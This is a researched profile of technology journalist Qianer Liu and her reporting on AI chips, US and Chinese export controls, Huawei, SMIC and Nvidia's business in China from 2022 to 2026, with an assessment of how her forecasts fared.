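# Qianer Liu: a technology journalist's career from the Financial Times to The Information

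## Who is Qianer Liu, and what is on record about her education and career?

Qianer Liu is a technology journalist in Hong Kong. She covers semiconductors and artificial intelligence in Asia for The Information, a subscription news site based in San Francisco, and previously worked for the Financial Times, the British business daily. Much of her reporting is about how Chinese companies get the chips that advanced AI needs, and which chips the US and Chinese governments allow them to buy.

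The supply of these chips matters because companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on thousands of them running together for weeks or months. A developer that cannot buy or rent enough has to train a smaller model or wait longer. Most developers prefer chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, but since October 2022 US export controls have banned the sale of its best chips to China or required a licence for it. Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models* reports that, as a result, Chinese start-ups had such trouble getting Nvidia processors that several city governments began to subsidise their computing costs.

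It is less clear how far the controls hold Chinese developers back. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. It also counted four Chinese models among the five best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The headline of a story Liu wrote with a colleague, listed on The Information's *Qianer Liu* page, attributes a delay at the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the controls.

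### The career record

Most of what is public about Qianer Liu's career is in two sentences of her author profile at The Information. According to the profile, she is based in Hong Kong and reports on semiconductors and AI in Asia. She was previously a reporter on Chinese technology and a researcher for South China at the Financial Times, and she has also worked at Lazada, an online retailer owned by the Chinese group Alibaba. The profile gives no dates for these jobs, and a later copy has the same wording.

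A researcher in a foreign bureau generally supports the correspondents by finding documents and people for their stories. The post usually comes before a reporter's, so Liu probably held it first, although the profile lists it second. The National Press Foundation introduced another journalist, Sue-Lin Wong, as the Financial Times' South China correspondent and described her territory as the southern mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. It credited her with opening the paper's bureau in Shenzhen, where she wrote about technology, trade, manufacturing and labour. Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company that recurs in Liu's later work, is also based in Shenzhen.

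It is not known where her job at Lazada falls in this sequence or what she did there. According to the *Lazada* page on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, the company is one of the largest e-commerce platforms in Southeast Asia, with more than a million active sellers a month. Alibaba acquired Lazada in 2016, but the description "Alibaba-owned" does not show whether she joined before or after the purchase. The connection is somewhat relevant to her current work because Alibaba is among the companies she covers.

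Qianer Liu's education is not public. She is a different person from her colleague Phoebe Liu. Chris Roush reported on the trade site Talking Biz News that Phoebe Liu had been hired to cover Nvidia.

Her bylines show fairly closely when she changed employers. Her last known solo story for the Financial Times, *SMIC plans to use its stock of US and Dutch-made equipment*, appeared on 6 February 2024. An article she wrote with Eleanor Olcott about computing subsidies for start-ups came out about a month later. Analyse Asia's newsletter *This Week in Asia #10* recommended it in an issue that also included coverage of China's "Two Sessions", the political meetings held each March. Benzinga's *No Chips, No Problem* dates the article to a Monday.

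The oldest story in her archive at The Information is about a Huawei-led project to make memory chips. Reuters' *Huawei-led Chinese firms aim to make advanced memory chips by 2026* (2024) summarised the story the day it came out, 25 April 2024. She therefore seems to have changed employers between early March and late April. Her profile also includes the line "Subscriber since 2024", which fits this timing but may only refer to when her account was opened. No hiring announcement is public, so her first day is unknown.

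### The Information and its Asia reporters

Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded The Information in 2013. It relies largely on subscriptions, which it sells by promoting its "exclusives", its label for stories based on facts it says it was first to report. Readers without a subscription usually see only a headline and a paragraph or two, so many people learn about Liu's reporting from news agencies and technology sites that summarise it.

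The Information's *Tech Reporter, Asia*, an undated job notice for a post in Singapore or Hong Kong, gives a fair idea of the work, although it does not describe Liu's own contract. The company, which claims 700,000 active readers, wants a reporter who will produce two or three stories a month, some of them short scoops and others longer features that contain news. That is slow for a daily paper, and it leaves time for the main task, building a network of sources among technology companies, founders, investors, customers and suppliers. Applicants need at least three years in a newsroom, a bachelor's degree or equivalent, and a record of breaking news. The reporter also appears on TITV, the site's daily video programme, and works with editors and reporters in San Francisco and New York. The company expects competitors to be following the new reporter's stories closely within six months.

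This way of working affects how an outsider can check the reporting. For the memory-chip story, The Information attributed Huawei's production target to two unnamed people close to the company. When Reuters asked Huawei and its partner Fujian Jinhua for comment, neither responded immediately. Readers are left to judge the story by the paper's reputation and by later events.

### AI chips, foundries and process nodes

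An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Neural networks turned out to need much the same kind of computation.

An AI chip needs fast memory as well as a fast processor, because the processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory chips, meets this need. The Decoder's *China aims to break free from Western tech reliance* explains that HBM transfers data faster than older memory while using less power. Connections between chips also matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Caixin Global's *White House's Squeeze on Nvidia Chip Exports Is Turning Into a Win* (2024) reports that in some tests Huawei's Ascend 910B outperformed the H20, a weakened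 chip that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia kept an edge through NVLink, which joins many chips into one more powerful system.

Software also makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers. Baidu, Iflytek and Meituan were already using Huawei chips in their language-model projects by then, according to Caixin Global, but Iflytek's chairman said moving to Huawei's platform took extra time because his engineers had to verify their algorithms again. For this reason, Chinese companies have often still wanted Nvidia's chips even when a domestic chip's specifications looked competitive.

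Nvidia and Huawei design their AI chips but rely on other companies, called foundries, to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is SMIC. Foundries classify their technology by process node, a generation named in nanometres, with 7nm followed by 5nm and then 3nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area and usually does more calculation with the same electricity.

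China struggles to make chips at the newer nodes. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* reported in 2026 that SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips, and that a second, Hua Hong, was preparing a 7nm process at a plant in Shanghai. To go much beyond 7nm, the leading foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC has to use older equipment, which takes more steps to produce the same pattern and tends to yield fewer working chips.

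Export controls can stop a Chinese AI company from buying finished Nvidia chips, and can also stop foreign foundries from making chips the company has designed itself. According to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*, Chinese designers have lost access to foundries such as TSMC and depend on SMIC instead. Some start-ups are trying to get around this by stacking chips in layers, which improves performance without smaller transistors. Their investors told the Financial Times that prototypes due in 2026 might match Nvidia's B200, which is much more powerful than any chip Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, but that production would not begin before mid-2027.

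### Export controls and Chinese restrictions, 2022–2026

Liu writes for readers who have some familiarity with rules that have changed almost every year. The restrictions came from Washington at first, but Beijing later began to discourage, and then block, purchases that Washington was prepared to allow.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, required licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. In November Nvidia brought out the A800, an A100 with slower connections to other chips, which stayed just inside the limits.
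- October 2023: BIS updated the rules on the 17th, a date recorded in CSET's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre. The new limits caught the A800. Nvidia answered with the H20, which has far less computing power than the H100 but plenty of fast memory.
- March 2024: At least 17 Chinese city governments had by now promised start-ups "computing vouchers", according to Benzinga. Tom's Hardware put their value at $140,000 to $280,000 each.
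- May 2024: Chinese regulators told local technology companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, as Liu reported in The Information.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies had until then been able to buy abroad.
- April 2025: The US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia warned on 15 April of about $5.5 billion in writedowns on stock and purchase commitments, TechPowerUp (2025) reported, and its shares fell roughly 6 per cent in after-hours trading.
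- Summer 2025: Washington reversed course in July and let H20 sales resume, and in August it agreed with Nvidia on a 15 per cent share of the revenue. It tightened the rules elsewhere, restricting shipments of chipmaking tools to foreign-owned plants in China, among them TSMC's, as The Information reported.
- Autumn 2025: China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia AI chips, including one made specially for the Chinese market. Domestic replacements used more electricity for the same work. OODA Loop's *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that local governments responded by raising subsidies, cutting the power bills of some large data centres by up to half.
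- December 2025: President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 belongs to an older generation than Nvidia's best chips but is far more powerful than the H20.
- January 2026: Beijing told companies not to buy the H200 unless necessary and banned the chips from entering the country, according to The Information.
- Later in 2026: American officials considered a cap on how many Nvidia chips each Chinese customer could buy, while Trump counted on a meeting with Xi Jinping to settle Nvidia's access to the market, The Information reported. Beijing went on encouraging companies to choose Chinese chips even where American rules had loosened, according to Dawn.

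## What did she report at the Financial Times?

Qianer Liu's main stories for the Financial Times date from December 2022 to March 2024, the first year and a half of the American export controls. Most are about how Chinese companies could still make or obtain advanced chips. She also reported on what Chinese regulators planned for AI models and video games.

### From researcher to reporter

Newspapers sometimes credit a bureau researcher at the end of a story but often give no credit, so a researcher can work at a paper for years and rarely be named in its archive.

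Liu has almost no bylines from her years as a researcher at the Financial Times. She may have worked with Sue-Lin Wong, the paper's South China correspondent, but no known story carries both their names.

By December 2022 Liu was writing about the chip industry under her own name. That month she reported that the sanctions had barely affected Hua Hong, a Shanghai foundry that mostly made chips at older process nodes for products such as cars and bank cards. The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for advanced nodes, so a company that stayed with older ones could still buy most of what it needed. In 2026 Hua Hong was preparing a 7nm process, which is the kind of chipmaking the controls are meant to prevent.

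In March 2023 she reported that Beijing was making it easier for a chosen group of chip companies to get subsidies. SMIC alone had already received 1.95 billion yuan, about $267 million, from the state in 2022, according to The China Project's *Huawei’s made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023). Subsidies matter more to a foundry under sanctions than to others, because it may have to make chips by methods that no commercial customer would pay for. Liu's longest investigation for the paper was about one such chip.

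### How Huawei and SMIC made the Kirin 9000S

At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro without saying who had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S. The chip was more advanced than most people outside China thought a Chinese foundry could produce. In November, Liu published a long account of how Huawei and the foundry SMIC had made it. She interviewed dozens of people, most of whom did not want to be named, and traced the chip's history from the American sanctions of 2020 to the finished phone.

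The US government blacklisted Huawei in 2019, but the company could still design its own processors and have TSMC make them. In 2020 the government ended this by barring foundries anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's designs without a licence. The Mate 40, released in October 2020, was Huawei's last 5G phone series for almost three years, according to a news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki. Its best processor, the Kirin 9000, was a 5nm chip made by TSMC. Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back* recounts that Huawei fell from the world's second-largest smartphone supplier in 2019 to tenth by the time the Mate 60 Pro appeared.

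SMIC was the only Chinese foundry with a realistic chance of replacing TSMC, but it could not buy EUV lithography machines, and in December 2020 the US government put it on the same blacklist as Huawei. It had older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A single exposure cannot print lines as close together as a 7nm chip needs. Engineers therefore divide a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them one after another on the same layer, a technique called multi-patterning. Each pass must line up almost perfectly with the one before, and each adds time and can introduce defects.

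TSMC and Intel had already made 7nm products without EUV, as TechInsights' *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out, although production was slower that way and the yield probably lower. SMIC had to do the same with less experience and with suppliers who might be forbidden to help.

Even so, SMIC made the chip with equipment from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to people who spoke to Koc and Hawkins (2024) for *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei’s new premium smartphone*. Their article came out a little over three months after Liu's and suggests that the phone was weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than the publicity around it implied.

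Huawei had also spent years building up suppliers at home. Its investment arm, Hubble, founded in 2019, put money into dozens of technology companies, many of them now part of China's chip supply chain. A source quoted in The Wall Street Journal said a stake gave Huawei priority over other customers, according to The China Project. The phone's radio transceiver came from a private company in Guangzhou whose backers included funds linked to the city government.

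Outsiders could confirm part of this story by taking the phone apart. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that specialises in teardowns, had a Mate 60 Pro in its Ottawa offices less than a week after sales began. Its engineers stripped the epoxy from the processor and found features on the silicon that they recognised from SMIC's manufacturing process. Hutcheson, who works there, described the chip as a 7nm device.

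Liu's interviews added most on yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. A teardown can show who made a chip and how finely, but to learn the yield a reporter needs people who have seen the production figures. The cost of each working chip is roughly the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. If a wafer holds 500 chips, a foundry with a yield of 80 per cent can sell 400 of them. At 40 per cent it can sell 200, and each has cost twice as much to make. Multi-patterning also raises the cost of the wafer.

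Neither company published its yield, so estimates varied by source. The newsletter ChinaTalk guessed at the time that it was respectable, since Huawei probably wouldn't launch a phone if it could sell only a few thousand at an enormous loss. It also offered another possible explanation, that Huawei had launched early to persuade the state to keep paying for advanced chips out of a new $40 billion fund. TechInsights thought the government might accept the losses if it wanted the chips for national security.

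In late 2023, nobody outside the two companies could say whether SMIC was able to make such chips in large numbers, or at a cost that anyone but the state would bear. Many experts expected the Mate 60 Pro to be a one-off. The next spring, Huawei released the Pura 70 series of phones, and a TechInsights teardown found a newer version of the same processor inside, Fortune (2024) reported. Huawei and SMIC could evidently make such chips again, but the new phones didn't show how much the chips cost to produce.

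American analysts were more interested in what else SMIC could do with the process than in the phone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged that China was still behind the state of the art but had narrowed the gap despite the controls. It expected the Chinese military to get access to the same production.

### Gaming cards as AI chips

In January 2024 Liu reported on one way Chinese AI companies were coping with a shortage of Nvidia's chips. Factories and workshops were buying Nvidia graphics cards meant for gaming PCs, removing the core components and mounting them on new circuit boards for AI work. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, she cited two factory managers and two chip buyers, and put the scale at thousands of cards a month.

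The trade was already known by then. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards into AI accelerators in December* notes that the site had covered it in November, after a post on the Chinese platform Baidu showed piles of RTX 4090 cards waiting for disassembly. Workers took off the processor and its memory, put both on a new board and fitted a different kind of cooler. Liu's story added testimony from people in the business and a sense of its size, with one factory reportedly converting over 4,000 cards in a month.

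The converted cards were a poor substitute for proper AI chips. A gaming processor has plenty of raw computing power but is weaker at the high-precision calculations that some large language models need in training. Slow connections between the cards also limit the benefit of buying more of them. The cards are therefore better suited to smaller models, or to running already trained models. Liu returned to the subject in 2025 with a story for The Information about black-market gaming chips.

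### The 5nm forecast

The shortage would ease more if SMIC could make AI chips as good as Nvidia's, and Liu's story of 6 February 2024 suggested that it might soon be able to. Under the headline "China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs", she reported that SMIC planned to make 5nm processors in Shanghai for Huawei's phones as early as that year, using American and Dutch equipment it already had in stock. If that went well, SMIC would next make the Ascend 920, an AI chip that Huawei hoped would rival Nvidia's H100, according to a summary of the plan in GZERO Media's *China’s powered-up chips*.

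The trade site Telecoms.com doubted some of this from the start. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) argued that Liu's unnamed sources probably had an interest in making Chinese chipmaking look good, though they might still be right. It also noted that foundries normally take two years to move from one node to the next, and that SMIC would be doing it in one. However, TechInsights had already written that multi-patterning could take SMIC to 5nm and perhaps 3nm, though with lower yields and higher costs.

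SMIC did not keep to the schedule. The Pura 70, which went on sale two months after the story, used an updated version of the existing Kirin. TechInsights described the next processor as "an incremental improvement", according to the report on SemiWiki. A clearer advance came only with the Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 Pro Max. In December 2025, nearly two years after Liu's story, TechInsights called it "China's most advanced domestic semiconductor manufacturing to date", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

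Even this chip is not quite 5nm. SMIC makes it with its N+3 process, which TechInsights placed between 7nm and 5nm but closer to 7nm, according to the hardware site Fudzilla. The research firm SemiAnalysis took a Kirin 9030 apart and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process. SMIC had packed its transistors about as densely as TSMC, but it needed much more multi-patterning and did not match N6 on cost or maturity. The faster version, the Kirin 9030 Pro, performed about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier and lagged further behind in efficiency.

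The forecast was therefore wrong about the date and, on these measurements, about how far SMIC would get. Liu may well have described the plan correctly, since a foundry can intend to start production in 2024 and fail. About two years passed between the Mate 60 Pro and the Kirin 9030, which is close to the normal interval that Telecoms.com had given. Liu's sources seem to have expected SMIC to move faster than better-equipped foundries usually do.

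Huawei's AI chips have fallen further short of the company's hopes. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In May 2026 Huawei announced that a new approach to chipmaking would soon let it match the leading Western processes, but it did not publish full details, according to Semafor.

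### AI licences and video games

Liu's reporting on regulation also included a forecast that proved more accurate. In July 2023 she reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wanted companies to obtain a licence before releasing a generative AI model, one that produces text or images. She cited two people close to Chinese regulators, according to China Economic Review's *China drawing up tighter AI rules*. A milder draft published in April would have let companies launch a product first and register it within ten working days. The new rules might appear in July, with the licensing system to follow, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI rules to be tighter than expected*, which relayed her story.

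The regulator and six other government bodies passed the rules on 13 July, effective 15 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *China: New Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Liu was right about the month. The final text was friendlier in tone to industry than her story might have led readers to expect. The firm noted that the rules openly encouraged AI companies to work together, in China and abroad.

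Confino (2023) explained in *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I.* that the rules applied to every chatbot open to the public. They made the provider responsible for whatever its service generated. A company had to take down unlawful content, stop users from producing more of it and set up a way for the public to complain, according to Morrison Foerster's *China: Interim Measures Governing Generative AI Issued, AI Law on the Way*.

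The rules required services able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. They did not create a general licence by name, but in practice the requirements worked much like one, because the large developers waited for official approval before opening their chatbots to everyone. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, and several competitors released theirs at about the same time. Liu's sources were right in substance that companies would need permission before release, rather than just having to register afterwards.

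Her other regulatory story from this period, in January 2024, was about Beijing abandoning a plan to limit how much video game players spend. The authority that licenses games had published draft rules in December 2023, including a ban on daily login rewards. Shares in Tencent and NetEase, the two largest Chinese games companies, fell sharply the same day.

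## What has she reported about AI chips in China since joining The Information?

In April 2024, in Liu's first known story for The Information, she and Scott Thurm reported that Huawei was leading a group of Chinese semiconductor companies that aimed to produce high-bandwidth memory by 2026, with money from the Chinese government. Since then she has mostly written about Nvidia's business in China: who buys its chips, whether the US and Chinese governments allow the sales, and what Chinese companies use instead. She has reported most of these stories alone.

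### The Huawei-led memory project

According to The Information, the group wanted the memory for Chinese alternatives to the Nvidia chips that the country could not buy. The memory's speed limits how fast a chip can run a language model. In a standard model, the processor has to read all the parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. As a rough calculation, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second needs about 44 milliseconds to read it once, so a single user gets at most 23 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. At 4 terabytes a second, the limit is about 57. Each reading can serve many users, but their conversations take up memory too.

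SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for this memory. They bond eight or more memory chips in a stack and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical channels. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each of eight layers has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the process, only about 85 per cent of the stacks will work. Liu returned to the subject in September 2024 in a newsletter for The Information from Semicon Taiwan, an industry fair, listing memory and power as bottlenecks for AI.

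Huawei was still using foreign memory well after the story came out. TechInsights took apart its Ascend 910C and found an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both suppliers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, so the memory was presumably old stock or came through other companies.

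In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap for its AI chips, which The Information called a rare public disclosure. The first version of the Ascend 950, due in early 2026, would have 128 gigabytes of Huawei-designed memory running at 1.6 terabytes a second. A second version, due at the end of the year, would have 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second, the same speed as the memory in Nvidia's H20. The timing matches what Liu and Thurm had reported. Huawei did not say at the time which company would manufacture the memory, so it is unclear whether it came from the group they described.

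### Smuggling and the black market

Later in 2024, Liu wrote about the smuggling of banned chips in The Information, under the headline "Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry." Calling the smuggling an industry implies that it has regular suppliers and customers and can survive the arrest of any one dealer.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Criminal cases give only a minimum for the size of the trade, and nobody has a reliable total. This makes it harder to judge how well the export controls work, because official sales figures leave out part of China's supply.

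In early 2025 she reported that DeepSeek had increased black-market demand for Nvidia gaming chips in China, according to the headline in The Information. That January, DeepSeek had released its R1 model for anyone to download and run. Investors took the model's efficiency as a sign that AI companies might need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day. Liu reported the opposite for black-market gaming chips. A good free model gave more companies a reason to run AI on their own machines, and converted gaming cards could handle that work.

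Smuggling also affected the legal trade. The Information reported in 2025 that an American lawmaker had responded to the smuggling with a bill on tracking AI chips. Within months, Chinese regulators were citing possible tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia's products.

### Chinese orders and Beijing's restrictions

In spring 2025, Liu reported in The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of the year, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia had earned $17 billion from China in its entire previous financial year, 13 per cent of its revenue. The buyers wanted the chips before an expected US ban on the H20. Their orders suggest that they largely ignored regulators' advice in 2024 to buy fewer Nvidia chips.

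The ban came in April as a licence requirement. TechNode (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in Beijing within days and said the company would keep adapting its products to the rules.

Nvidia's accounts later came close to Liu's figure. In May the company said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. These amounts total $15.1 billion. Orders are not the same as revenue, and the periods do not match exactly, but Liu's two sources evidently had a good idea of Nvidia's orders.

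Washington let H20 sales resume that summer, but in August 2025 Liu reported that China's internet regulator had ordered companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips over data security. The Information attributed this to three people briefed on the matter. Liu then reported, also in The Information, that Nvidia had told suppliers to halt H20 production.

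The regulator publicly claimed that American experts had described "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" in Nvidia's chips, according to Zhang (2025) in the Chinese business site TMTPost. Huang said the accusation had surprised Nvidia, because Chinese officials had been urging the company to get licences for the H20.

Two later reports support the August story. In September the Financial Times reported, also from three sources, that the regulator had told companies to end their tests and orders of another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) shows that the Financial Times then removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips, so the order may have been narrower than it first appeared. Nvidia's shares were down 3 per cent that afternoon, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from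 China* (2025). Nvidia also reported in its securities filings that customers in China had stopped buying the H20 over the summer, as Berman noted in The Wire China. The filings are weaker evidence, because Nvidia had only just regained permission to sell the chip and US restrictions caused some of the gap in sales.

In November 2025 Liu reported that the US government would block Nvidia from selling the B30A, a scaled-back chip from its newer Blackwell generation, in China. Two Nvidia employees told her the company was changing the design in the hope that officials would reconsider, according to Reuters' summary in ARY News, *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*. Huang said at about the same time that Nvidia had no plans to ship Blackwell chips to China, The Information reported. Trump's concession in December covered only the H200, so the Blackwell chips remained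 blocked.

On 7 January 2026, Liu reported in The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had asked some technology companies that week to stop ordering Nvidia's H200 chips and might require them to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2026). That same week, Huang described Chinese demand as "quite high" and said Nvidia had started up its supply chain to meet it, according to Carroll's *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the companies wanted the chips but their government did not want them to buy them. Soon afterwards, Liu reported in The Information that Beijing would allow purchases only in special circumstances.

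Events over the next four months broadly confirmed her reporting. In March, Huang said Nvidia had an American licence, orders were advancing and production had restarted (Caixin, 2026). But in May, a week after he joined Trump on a state visit to China, Nvidia still did not know whether it could sell the H200 there, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). Low (2026), in *China Spurns Nvidia AI Chip Trump Says It Has Permission To Buy*, suggested that Beijing was bargaining and wanted Blackwell chips if it was going to buy American ones at all.

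In 2026, two people with direct knowledge also told Liu that Beijing planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s because soaring demand had left them short of chips, The Information reported. Until then, the government had withheld permission because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

### Chinese alternatives to Nvidia

Beijing's bans would have been much harder on Chinese AI companies without domestic chips to fall back on. In mid-2025, Liu wrote in The Information that Huawei, the leading candidate to supply them, was struggling to win customers in China.

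Around that time, an American official said Huawei could make only a limited number of AI chips in 2025, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a Communist Party newspaper that the US was overrating them. Both men had reasons to play Huawei down, Ren because trade talks were under way and the official because he was defending the export controls. Their remarks also don't explain why sales were weak. Huawei might have had too few chips to sell, or customers might not have wanted to rewrite software they had built for Nvidia's chips.

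Liu's next story on Huawei covered an attempt to solve the software problem. Two people with knowledge of the plan told her that Huawei was redesigning its next AI chip to handle a wider range of AI work, according to The Information. The Ascend chips relied heavily on circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, the most common operation in a neural network. They did this quickly but were less flexible for developers trying something unusual. GPUs from Nvidia and its American rival AMD have many small, general-purpose processing units that programmers can use in more varied ways. The sources said a chip closer to this design would make it easier for Chinese developers to switch to Huawei's chips.

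Huawei's roadmap supported the story a few months later. The company said the Ascend 950 would let programmers split a task into many parallel threads, as they do on Nvidia's GPUs. This makes it easier to adapt existing programs, although they still need changes to run on Huawei's chips.

In September 2025, Liu reported that Alibaba and Baidu had adopted their own AI chips, which The Information's headline called a major shift for Chinese technology. Both companies were among Nvidia's most important customers in China, so using their own chips could reduce Nvidia's sales even if they sold none to others.

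Good evidence of Alibaba's part in this came later. Its chip unit, T-Head, published details of a processor called the Zhenwu 810E on 29 January 2026. The next day the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba's AI chips had reached the 100,000 mark, ahead of Cambricon, a specialist Chinese chip designer.

By then Huawei's position had improved too. In May 2026 Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Briefs.co's *Huawei Just Unveiled A New Chip Approach* (2026). This is consistent with Liu's story of a year earlier, because Huawei had been losing to Nvidia when customers could choose, and the two governments had since removed most of that choice.

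### The surplus forecast and her own views

Towards the end of 2025, Liu drew some of this reporting together in two pieces listed by The Information: a news story headlined "China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia", followed by a signed analysis, "Why China Doesn't Want to Buy More Nvidia Chips".

The analysis opens by claiming that China has "managed to turn the situation around" three years after the American restrictions, and will have more AI chips than its companies need for the next five years. Liu attributed the estimates behind this claim to the investment bank Jefferies. According to The Information, Jefferies expected a surplus because Chinese chipmakers were catching up and technology companies had stockpiled Nvidia chips, bought openly and on the black market.

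The forecast of a surplus soon proved wrong. Liu's own stories from 2026 describe a shortage, with AI companies straining to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Demand had grown quickly, and Beijing's restrictions on the H200 kept out chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Jefferies made the forecast, but Liu is partly responsible for the error because she stated it as fact in her opening lines.

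This article is the closest she is known to have come to giving an opinion on export controls. Its opening implies that the controls had failed to keep China short of chips, but she did not argue that Washington should tighten or drop them. Most of the opinions in her news stories belong to other people. Her sources, for example, thought Huawei's redesign would help developers leave Nvidia.

She has no known public position on the risks of AI, and there is no known podcast or video interview in which she discusses her views.

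### Her coverage in 2026

In 2026 Liu has written about shortages as often as about sanctions. In January she reported in The Information that TSMC could not make AI chips fast enough, which matters well beyond China because TSMC manufactures the best processors of Nvidia and most of its competitors. A few weeks or months later she wrote there that orders from Alibaba and other large companies were helping China's own memory suppliers. Her story about Huawei's memory project had appeared two years earlier.

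She has also continued to cover Nvidia's efforts to return to China. In August, she reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that the company planned to begin shipping small batches of a new China-specific chip by the end of the year. Her sources were two employees. Several Chinese customers had already placed orders. It is too early to say whether Nvidia will meet the date.

A month later, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reported that Beijing had signalled that some companies could buy a different Nvidia product, a new chip built for high-end professional computers. Liu cited two people familiar with the matter. The concession would be modest, giving companies some extra computing power while leaving most of the market for data-centre chips to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

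In October, The Information hired another reporter, Claudia Chong, to cover AI and data centres in China, and she may also write about chip smuggling, according to Talking Biz News' *Chong to cover AI and data centers in China for The Information*. Liu has reported on both subjects, so some of that work may now pass to Chong.

Liu's latest known story, from November 2026, is about Taiwan. *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending* reported that the foundry was considering a move into memory, citing two people with direct knowledge. According to a passage quoted by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, they said TSMC had recently begun drawing up plans for 3D DRAM at the request of Nvidia, its biggest customer. Ordinary DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has its storage cells laid out flat, while 3D DRAM stacks them in layers within a single chip, which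 would fit more memory into the same area. Nvidia wanted another supplier because the AI boom had made memory scarce and expensive.

TSMC responded that it was a dedicated foundry for logic chips, which process data, and would remain one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* treated this as in effect a denial, and noted that the technology was still years from the market. According to Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, people in Taiwan's chip industry also thought TSMC was unlikely to move into memory on a large scale in the near term. But the statement TSMC gave Tom's Hardware was about its core business and did not directly address whether it had drawn up plans for 3D DRAM. Liu's story could be accurate even if TSMC never sells a memory chip, since companies can study a new product for years without making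 it.

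## Who are her regular co-authors, and what do they write about together?

More than half of Qianer Liu's stories at The Information have a co-author. Her regular co-authors are Juro Osawa, Wayne Ma, Jing Yang and Anissa Gardizy. With them she has covered subjects outside her usual beat, such as Apple's phones, the ownership of TikTok and faulty servers in American data centres. She has reported most of her stories about Nvidia's sales in China by herself.

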